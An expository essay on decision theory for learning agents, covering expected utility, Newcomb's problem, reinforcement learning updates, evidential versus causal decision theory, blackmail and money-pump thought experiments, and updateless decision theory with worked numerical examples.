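# Idealized Decision Theory and How Learning Agents Choose Actions

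## Background: expected utility, Newcomb's problem and reinforcement learning

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. An idealized decision theory defines the best available action or the best policy, even if no machine could compute it. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every observation the agent might make. An idealized definition of perfect chess play, for example, is to follow every line of play to its end and work back from the results. No computer could finish this calculation, but it defines the ideal that practical chess programs approximate.

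Soares and Fallenstein wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory behind safe AI. They wanted a general procedure that takes a description of a world and of one agent inside it, and returns the best action open to that agent. They grant that nobody could run it, but argue that someone who cannot state what a good decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to build shortcuts for making one.

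### Expected utility

The usual starting point is expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, larger for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes the action:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$, and $P_a(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent does $a$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

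Suppose a courier can take the motorway or a back road. The motorway is clear with probability 0.8, and then the parcel arrives early (utility 10). With probability 0.2 there is a jam and the parcel arrives late (utility 0). On the back road it always arrives on time (utility 7). The motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 7, so the courier should take it. A courier who might lose the job over one late parcel would assign a much lower utility to a late delivery. If that utility were −10, the motorway's expected utility would be only 6, and the courier should take the back road.

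Most of the researchers relevant here accept the averaging but disagree about the subscript in $P_a(o)$, that is, about what it means for an outcome to have some probability *if* the agent does $a$. This disagreement makes no difference in the courier example, because the traffic is unrelated to how couriers make decisions.

### Newcomb's problem

It makes a very large difference in Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's restatement of the problem and his comments on letters from readers of *Scientific American*.

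In Newcomb's problem, a being who predicts people's choices with great accuracy sets out two boxes. Box 1 contains 1,000 dollars, and box 2 contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only box 2. The being put the million in box 2 if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box. It left box 2 empty if it predicted that the chooser would take both boxes or let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide. The chooser knows all of this and chooses after the being has filled box 2 or left it empty.

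| | Million in box 2 | Box 2 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Take only box 2 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The dominance argument favors taking both boxes. The million dollars is either already in box 2 or not, and the chooser's decision can't change that. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more.

The argument from expected gain favors taking only box 2. Let $p$ be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the person makes. Someone who takes only box 2 expects $p$ × 1,000,000 dollars, while someone who takes both expects 1,000 + (1 − $p$) × 1,000,000. With $p$ = 0.99, that is 990,000 dollars against 11,000. If utility is proportional to money, taking only box 2 has the higher expected utility whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5005, so the being only has to predict slightly better than chance.

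Nozick thought that dismissing the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the being was too simple. People who take both boxes because of this argument expect to find box 2 empty and to leave with 1,000 dollars. They still think they have chosen correctly, because box 2 would have been empty even if they had taken it alone.

A better objection is that whether dominance applies depends on how the columns are defined. If the columns are labelled "prediction correct" and "prediction incorrect", taking both boxes pays 1,000 in the first column and 1,001,000 in the second, while taking only box 2 pays 1,000,000 and 0. Neither choice is better in both columns, so dominance doesn't favour either. One might therefore allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the columns are the same whatever the agent does, which rules it out for the original table. Nozick stated this rule in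 1969 but rejected it because of cases like the following. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a leaning towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball to make an early death less likely. The choice affects what the son should believe about his father, but not who his father was.

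Nozick cautioned that whatever makes one case in such a parallel easy and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the parallel should explain why Newcomb's case seems less clear. One-boxers who claim that the problem is equivalent to one in which the chooser moves first and openly should explain this too.

Almost none of the two-boxers who wrote in tried to explain where the one-boxers had gone wrong. The economist William Bamberger, an exception, argued that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with the average winnings of people who take two, when they should compare the two payoffs open to a single individual. This seems close to the central issue, and it will matter for machines that learn from averages.

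Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve Newcomb's problem, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. The rest proposed some form of cheating or found the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

### A program that will take exactly one action

Now suppose the chooser is a deterministic computer program, and the being predicts its choice by reading the code. If the code leads to taking only box 2, anyone can confirm this by tracing through it, and "the program takes both boxes" is false in much the way that "7 + 5 = 13" is false. Yet to call taking only box 2 the better choice, we have to say what the program would have received if it had taken both.

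There are at least two ways to work out what the program would have received if it had taken both boxes. One is to change only the output and keep everything before it the same. The being has then read the original code and put the million in the box, so taking both would have brought $1,001,000. The other is to suppose that the code itself led to "take both". The being would have seen this when it read the code and left the box empty, so taking both would have brought $1,000. The program actually gets $1,000,000 by taking one box, which is a mistake on the first reading but the better choice on the second.

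A chess program can evaluate moves it won't play because its programmers give it the rules of chess, which determine the next position for every legal move. Evaluating actions it won't take becomes harder when the program is part of the world it is evaluating, particularly when something else in that world depends on the same code. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that maximizing expected utility does not identify a best action without a method for constructing the worlds in which the agent acts differently. They believed that no satisfactory method existed yet.

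An agent usually doesn't know what it will do until it has finished deliberating, so it can consider each option without contradicting anything it knows. But this doesn't settle what the agent should hold constant while it considers an option, which is where the two readings of the program's choice differ.

### Reinforcement learning

Most machines that learn to choose do so by trying actions and adjusting to the results, without a built-in theory of counterfactuals. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for doing this when the results come as a numerical reward.

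The standard setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent observes the state $s$ of the world and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that choosing a policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards is an instance of maximizing expected utility.

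Usually the sum is a discounted one, called the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 gives earlier rewards more weight and, if the rewards are bounded, keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma$ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. An agent with $\gamma$ = 0 maximizes only the next reward.

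The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to estimate the action values of the best policy without a model of the world. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. After each step it corrects the entry for what it just did:

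$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the gap that each update closes. If the old entry is 4, the reward is 1, the highest next entry is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then the new estimate is 10 and the entry rises to 4.6. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the table converges to the true values of the best policy with probability 1, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

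An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry may abandon a good action after one unlucky result and never return to it. On a standard set of 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, such an agent found the best action in only about a third of them. So the agent has to explore by continuing to try other actions. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it takes the action with the highest entry most of the time, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. Under the softmax rule, it takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, and a lower temperature $\tau$ makes it favour actions with higher entries more strongly. If two actions have entries of 1 and 2, the agent takes the worse one with a probability of 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1.

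Exploration also lets a learner get around the puzzle about actions it will not take. Instead of a theory of what would happen, it has a record of what happened when it took the action. The average of those outcomes is the kind of average Bamberger objected to. Whether it is a good guide depends on why those outcomes followed the action.

Policy-gradient methods can do without a table of action values. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, for example), and after acting the agent changes them by

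$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient makes the action just taken more probable, and the agent moves them further when the return that followed was larger. Averaged over many trials, these moves point towards higher expected return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes how developers use both value-based and policy-based methods to train language models.

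All of this relies on an assumption about the world that is easy to overlook. In an MDP, the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is

$$P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

and the policy enters only through the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The other factors contain the state and the action and nothing else about the agent. Two agents that take the same action in the same state face the same odds, even if one of them was certain to take it and the other does so one time in a thousand. The derivation of the policy-gradient formula uses this, since it treats a change in $\theta$ as changing $\pi$ and leaving the world's probabilities alone.

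Newcomb's problem does not fit this framework. Treating the contents of box 2 as a hidden state, with the million present at some fixed probability $q$, leaves out the predictor, because agents that choose differently find the million there at different rates. In that model, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more than taking only box 2, whatever the value of $q$.

Less exotic cases have the same structure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues note in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) that human drivers come to anticipate how a self-driving car behaves, and that users of a recommendation system adapt to what they know of it. Whether another driver pulls out in front of the car may depend on what such cars generally do, and not only on what this one does in the next second. Aryal and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by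 Bell and colleagues that agents which learn action values may fail to converge to the best policy in such environments. This leaves open what these agents converge to instead, if anything, and which decision theory, if any, describes what a learner comes to do when the world responds to how it decides as well as to what it does.

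## Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell an agent to maximize expected utility, but they calculate the probabilities $P_a(o)$ differently. EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

$$V_{\text{EDT}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

This is the utility the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken action $a$. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the theory in the 1960s and stated it without using any notion of cause and effect.

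CDT counts only what the action brings about. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper expressed this with counterfactuals, so that $P_a(o)$ is the probability that $o$ would happen if the agent were to do $a$. Another version uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

$$V_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(a))\,U(o)$$

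Here $do(a)$ stands for an intervention. One removes the arrows into the action's node, sets the node to $a$, and works out the consequences along the remaining arrows. Anything that is not downstream of the action keeps its probability. For example, conditioning on a low barometer reading makes a storm more probable because the reading is evidence of one, but intervening to push the needle down by hand doesn't change the storm's probability.

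In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's character affects both the prediction and the choice. EDT conditions on the choice, which changes the probability that box 2 is full. It therefore supports the argument from expected gain and recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. CDT treats the choice as an intervention, which removes character's effect on the choice and so does not change that probability. It therefore supports the dominance argument and recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

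The argument from expected gain is incomplete. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) stresses that the chooser has to condition on everything she knows as well as on her action. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only what she studies, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can work out that box 2 is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT also recommends taking both. The theories conflict only if the choice still gives the chooser some evidence about what the box contains.

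### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two cannot communicate, and each knows that the other is a copy. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Neither player's action affects the other's, so a CDT agent assigns a fixed probability $p$ to its twin cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2$p$ and defection 3$p$ + (1 − $p$) = 2$p$ + 1, so the agent defects. An EDT agent takes into account that identical programs in identical situations act alike, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

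EDT can recommend cooperation even when the copy is imperfect. If the other player matches the agent's action with probability $m$, the expected payoff under EDT is $2m$ for cooperation and $3 - 2m$ for defection, so EDT recommends cooperation whenever $m$ is above 0.75. At $m = 0.9$, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperation and 1.2 for defection.

Soares and Fallenstein think CDT gets this case wrong, but they accept that a programmer who can rewrite one of the players after the copying should make it defect. They also think a programmer writing the program that will play against its own copy should not write one that follows CDT. A defender of CDT can agree with both claims, since writing the program affects both players while choosing an action affects only one. The two sides still disagree about whether an agent in the middle of the game should choose as if it were still writing the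 program.

Neal considers a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two people from the same population, with payoffs of a million and a thousand dollars as in Newcomb's problem. Each person's choice is some evidence about what the other will do. EDT recommends cooperation if cooperating raises the probability that the other person cooperates by more than 0.0005 and defecting lowers it by as much. Someone who had seen fewer than 1,000 members of the population choose, half of them each way, should regard their own choice as at least that informative. Neal still favours defection, because if members of one population play each other in random pairs, defectors get 1,000 dollars more on average than cooperators. Cooperators could do better on average if there were several populations with different rates of cooperation and people played only within their own, but players don't choose which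 population they come from.

### The case against evidential decision theory

The best-known objection to EDT is the smoking lesion. Susan lives in a world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. Suppose she values smoking at 10 and cancer at −1,000, and that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer. Under a simple application of EDT, smoking has an expected value of 10 − 200 = −190 and abstaining has an expected value of −20, so she should abstain. But abstaining would not protect her from cancer. Whether or not she has the lesion, she is 10 better off if she smokes, and almost everyone who has written about the case thinks she should.

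Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion presumably works by making people want to smoke. Susan can notice this desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Once she takes it into account, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking after all. Neal finds this reply too clever, and suspects that people who agree that Susan should smoke are simply reasoning about causes.

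The reply also works only if the common cause acts through something the agent can observe in herself. If the lesion instead affected which decision rule people use, Susan would learn whether she is likely to have it only by deciding. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, considers this absurd because people with the lesion would have to smoke more even if they had never heard of the correlation, and those people would make the same choice under either rule. Neal answers with a story in which everyone knows about the correlation and wants to smoke, so only their decision rules differ. He admits the story is implausible, though not much more so than the original.

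Soares and Fallenstein designed a case to which the tickle reply does not apply. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and can predict perfectly whether the agent would pay 100 million dollars on receiving a certain message. She sends the message if there is a scandal or the agent would pay, but not both. The message explains all this and asks for the money. Soares and Fallenstein call the case evidential blackmail, and others call it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

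Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Noticing its own inclinations doesn't stop it from paying, because the rule for sending the message ties the scandal to what the agent actually does.

The scandal is equally likely whether an agent is disposed to pay or to refuse. An agent disposed to pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it expects to lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars. An agent disposed to refuse, such as a CDT agent, loses money only if the scandal is real, so it expects to lose 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million dollars.

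This seems to me the more serious of the two objections, since the agent loses money by its own standards.

Before any message arrives, an EDT agent would calculate that it is better to be an agent that refuses. It goes wrong because it decides again after reading the message. A defender of EDT could therefore keep the conditional probabilities but have the agent judge its options from before the message arrives, which is the idea behind updateless decision theory.

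### The case against causal decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a defender of CDT, replied in 1981 that the predictor rewards irrationality. The two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the box that could have held it was already empty when they reached it. The philosopher Schwarz likewise holds that taking both boxes is rational, even though almost everyone who takes one gets rich.

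The reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a rational choice is one that foreseeably goes with doing well. Neal offers a case that is harder for one-boxers. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and puts the million in every box 2 if most people would take one box. Participants know how large the majority is, but not which choice it favours. Someone who considers herself typical should treat her own choice as evidence of what the majority does, so EDT can recommend taking one box. But either everyone's box 2 contains the million or nobody's does, so two-boxers always leave with 1,000 dollars more than one-boxers.

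CDT has a different problem when no option is better in every case. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has made a very reliable prediction of which city the man will be in, and is going there. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. If he thinks Death will be in Aleppo with probability $q$, CDT gives him a chance $q$ of surviving if he stays and $1 - q$ if he flees. But as he becomes inclined to flee, $q$ rises and staying looks better, and the reverse happens as he becomes inclined to stay.

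Jeffrey (1983) calls an option ratifiable if it is still the best one supposing the agent has finally decided on it. The trouble in the Death case is that neither city is ratifiable. Tossing a fair coin is ratifiable, provided that Death can't predict the toss, because both cities are then equally safe. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because someone who has decided on one box should expect to find the million there and would gain another 1,000 by taking both. Similarly, a policy is ratifiable if each action it chooses is best given that the agent follows that policy.

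A ratifiable option isn't always a good one. Suppose a benefactor predicts which city the man will go to and leaves gold coins there, ten if the city is Damascus and one if it is Aleppo. Going to Aleppo is ratifiable, because a man who has decided on Aleppo should expect to find one coin there and none in Damascus. He would still do better to be someone who goes to Damascus, since he could then expect to find ten.

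In 2014, Ahmed modified Death in Damascus by adding a merchant. For a small fee, the merchant will choose the man's destination by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. CDT recommends against paying because it calculates his chance of survival as one-half with the coin and always at least one-half in the better of the two cities. But if he chooses for himself, he will almost certainly die. *Frustration and Delay* describes a related case in which a CDT agent declines a free $1,000 and foreseeably gets nothing in return.

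*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who exploits this weakness. She offers two boxes at 1 dollar each, and the buyer may take one or neither. She has put 3 dollars in every box that she predicted the buyer would not take. She predicts at most one purchase, so the buyer must think that at least one of the boxes is full with probability one half or more. By CDT's calculation that box is worth at least 1.50 dollars, so a CDT agent buys it. If the seller is right 75% of the time, whichever box the buyer takes, then the box he takes contains 3 dollars only a quarter of the time. It is worth 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents.

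Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* also discusses a second version with an earlier stage, in which the buyer may pay 20 cents to avoid the sale altogether. A CDT agent who foresees that he will buy a box, and lose 25 cents on average, pays the 20 cents. This guarantees that he loses money, although he could have skipped the fee and bought nothing. Philosophers call a series of offers that guarantees such a loss a Dutch book.

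Lewis's reply is less convincing here. Two-boxers can say that the million was never available to them, but this buyer could have walked away without losing anything. A better reply is that he should choose a box by tossing a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, she is right only half the time, and he gains 50 cents on average. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts he will randomize. If he doesn't randomize, none of his options is ratifiable, because deciding on either box makes the other look better, and deciding on neither gives him reason to expect 3 dollars in both.

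Neal questions whether such a sale is possible. He argues that in a related betting problem, someone who reasons by CDT would keep changing their mind until their final choice was effectively random. Forbidding random choices would then amount to forbidding CDT. Neal suggests that the same may be true of the sale but doesn't show it. The argument is also weaker for a deterministic program, because a seller with a copy of the code could follow its changes of mind through to the final choice.

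Abram Demski's note *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a more general way to take money from a CDT agent. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is still undecided and thinks box 2 is 50% likely to be full. Along with taking both boxes, it can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays 1 dollar if box 2 is full. By CDT, the ticket is worth 50 cents, so the agent buys it. Once it has taken both boxes, it thinks box 2 is only 1% likely to be full, so it will sell the ticket back for 2 cents, losing 38 cents whatever the box contains. The scheme needs an agent that is unsure what it will do. A causalist can answer that a competent CDT agent knows beforehand that it will take both boxes, so it would value the ticket at 1 cent and not buy it.

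### What it means for a theory to perform better

Arguments about which theory's followers end up richer depend on which people are compared. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes taking the point of view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt a decision theory $d$, for example through education, and scoring $d$ by $E(U(d))$, the average utility that people would then have.

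Sjölander also proposes a third rule, personal decision theory. He reads EDT and CDT as using averages over a population, whereas personal decision theory tells each agent to maximize the utility that they themselves would get. Suppose smoking would make 60% of people happy and abstaining would make the other 40% happy. If everyone correctly followed CDT in Sjölander's sense, everyone would smoke and 60% would be happy. Under personal decision theory, everyone would be happy because each person would choose the option that suits them.

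He proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other rule, and that CDT scores at least as well as EDT, under two assumptions. The first is that the theory people follow affects their utility only through their actions. The second is that their beliefs are correct in the respects their theory uses. For personal decision theory, the second assumption means that each agent knows exactly what they would get from every action. It is hardly surprising that the rule does so well with that knowledge, and the theorem offers little guidance to agents who are uncertain about themselves. Many causalists would also say that CDT was always about the agent's own prospects.

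The first assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Personal decision theory and CDT both recommend two boxes there, and Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats their followers alike. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when the population switches from EDT to CDT. CDT scores higher than EDT if

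$$\Delta < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

and EDT scores higher if $\Delta$ is above 0.001. A predictor who goes only by age and schooling may be quite accurate, but teaching people a new decision theory changes neither, so $\Delta$ is zero and CDT wins. If the predictor can detect the theory a person follows, $\Delta$ may be close to 1 and EDT wins easily. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't settle which theory scores higher. Two-boxers can accept all of this and still take both boxes, since the measure ranks theories to teach and the person in front of the boxes is choosing an action.

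### How the predictor works

Neal also thinks that it matters how the predictor works, but in his view this affects which choice is right. He argues that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, and that this answer is sometimes to take one box.

With existing technology, a predictor could sort people into categories and record how often people in each category take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. By randomizing some predictions, the predictor can be right 77% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. That accuracy is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

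An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 gives some idea of how people behave when faced with such a predictor. They told 40 participants that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of people who chose one box had found the prize in it, against 17% of those who chose both. There was no program, and the stakes were about a dollar. 65% of the participants took one box. The researchers later fitted a simple rule to the earlier answers that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. This figure is probably too high, because they tested the rule on the same 40 people.

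Neal thinks one should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories. The chooser's upbringing, reading or genes may have influenced both her decision and the decisions of the people in the predictor's records, but she doesn't know which of these matter. Neal argues that she would take both boxes if she knew the whole causal story, whatever it turned out to be, so she should take both without knowing it. Ahmed rejects this kind of argument. Her action is evidence about what is in the box before she learns the causal story, but not afterwards, so she faces two different problems and may answer them differently. He thinks that assuming otherwise means assuming that EDT is false.

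Near-perfect prediction is another matter. Neal argues that it would require a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind, which identifies mental states by what they do, the simulation would be conscious. The chooser then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her 1,000 dollars. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real box. With even odds, the causal advantage of taking one box is

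$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

dollars, so CDT recommends one box too. This assumes that the simulation cares what happens to the real person. If it doesn't, CDT goes back to recommending both boxes.

Neal mainly discusses human choosers, whom it may never be possible to simulate this way. An AI program on a digital computer is easy to copy, and a predictor could predict its choice perfectly by running the copy in the same artificial surroundings. Neal leaves open whether the program should choose as a human should. His argument for taking one box also depends on the copy being conscious and wondering whether it is real. A predictor could work out what a simple program will do by reading its code, without creating a conscious copy or relying on statistics about categories of people.

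## Choosing a policy before observing: updateless decision theory

In the evidential blackmail case, an EDT agent pays 100 million dollars after reading the message, although beforehand it would have preferred to be an agent that refuses. CDT agents face the same kind of conflict in other cases. Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this conflict. A UDT agent works out which policy is best as judged before any observation, then takes the action that policy gives for what it observes.

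Updateless decision theory makes two changes to the usual procedure, which people often treat as one. It compares whole policies instead of single actions, and it judges them by the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything.

Comparing policies is not enough if the agent evaluates them with its updated beliefs. An EDT agent that has read the message could compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing, but refusing would still imply a scandal, so it would still pay. Using the earlier probabilities isn't always enough either, if the agent considers only its response to what it saw. Suppose an agent sees the number 1 and its copy sees the number 2. Each must answer A or B, and each gets 10 dollars if their answers differ. An agent that considers only its answer to the number 1 has no reason to prefer A or B, and the two may well give the same answer and get nothing. If both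 follow the policy "A for 1, B for 2", they always get the money.

With both changes, the rule is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_o P_\pi(o)\,U(o)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all maps from observations to actions, and $P_\pi(o)$ is the prior probability of outcome $o$ if the agent follows $\pi$. On observing $x$, the agent does $\pi^*(x)$. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that the agent can do the whole calculation before any input arrives. After that it only has to remember the best policy and look up the answer.

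The formula does not settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because $P_\pi(o)$ can be read evidentially or causally. In the twin prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to observe, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, and an updateless agent that counts only causal effects still defects.

### Why the rule usually changes nothing

Suppose the policy has no effect on how likely each observation is, and what happens after observation $x$ depends only on the action the agent takes then. The expected utility of a policy is then

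$$EU(\pi) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid x, \pi(x)]$$

and the agent can maximize each term separately. For each $x$ it picks the action that is best given $x$, which is what an agent that updates would do too.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post in which the computer engineer Wei Dai first described UDT, gives the example of an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those remaining, so after seeing one red ball drawn, the agent answers 4/9. Its answers depend on what it has seen, as a Bayesian's would, although it chose the policy without updating on anything.

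The two theories can lead to different actions when the policy affects which observations the agent makes, or when the outcome after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which a driver offers someone dying in the desert a lift to the city in return for a promise to pay on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise, but she is very good at detecting lies. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the payment at $1,000, the loss from dying at $1,000,000 and the driver's accuracy at 99%.

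Once in the city, a CDT agent refuses to pay because it sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows that it is safe, and paying would only be evidence that it is 1,000 dollars poorer. If the agents can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

Under UDT, the agent compares the policies from before the driver decides. If she misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often, the expected values are:

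$$\text{pay: } 0.99 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

$$\text{refuse: } 0.99 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) + 0.01 \times 0 = -990{,}000$$

The agent therefore pays when it reaches the city. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* notes that nothing about the driver is contrived, since she is acting in her own interest.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same as Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent would leave the 1,000 dollars behind on seeing both boxes full. Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains the difference, since refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They may be right, but someone who is confident about taking both boxes could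 instead use the equivalence to conclude that a purely selfish agent shouldn't pay the driver.

### Counterfactual blackmail

In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, the agent's policy also affects what it observes. A researcher has the source code of an artificial agent that trades shares, and he can predict perfectly what it would do. He has written a computer virus that would cost him and the agent at least 150 million dollars each. After he releases it, the agent has a day to stop it by paying him 100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

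Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million. But an agent receives the threat only if its policy is to pay, so a policy of paying loses 100 million and a policy of refusing loses nothing.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher is an imperfect predictor. Suppose he threatens a fraction $q$ of the agents that would pay and a fraction $1 - q$ of those that would refuse. Payers lose $100q$ million on average and refusers lose $150(1 - q)$ million, so refusing is better whenever $q$ is above 0.6. At $q$ = 0.9, payers lose 90 million on average and refusers lose 15 million, although the virus still goes off for the 10% of refusers he threatens.

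Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent choosing a policy can always choose to act as an updating agent would, but an updating agent can't always act on the best policy. So UDT never does worse than updating, but only if performance is measured by expected utility under the prior. Choosing in advance also doesn't help with every kind of blackmail. A causal version of UDT still pays if the researcher bases his prediction on an older copy of its code.

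### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing in return, unlike the hitchhiker, who pays after being rescued. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009.

A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this. Omega tells the agent that the coin came up tails and asks for the 100 dollars.

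Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. UDT therefore recommends paying. This holds for quite poor predictors too. If being disposed to pay raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by $\Delta$, paying is the better policy as long as 5,000$\Delta$ exceeds 50, so $\Delta$ only has to be above 0.01.

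CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they know the coin landed tails, although both would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. Agreeing had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, but this no longer benefits an agent that knows the result was tails. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether it should still give weight to an outcome it knows did not happen.

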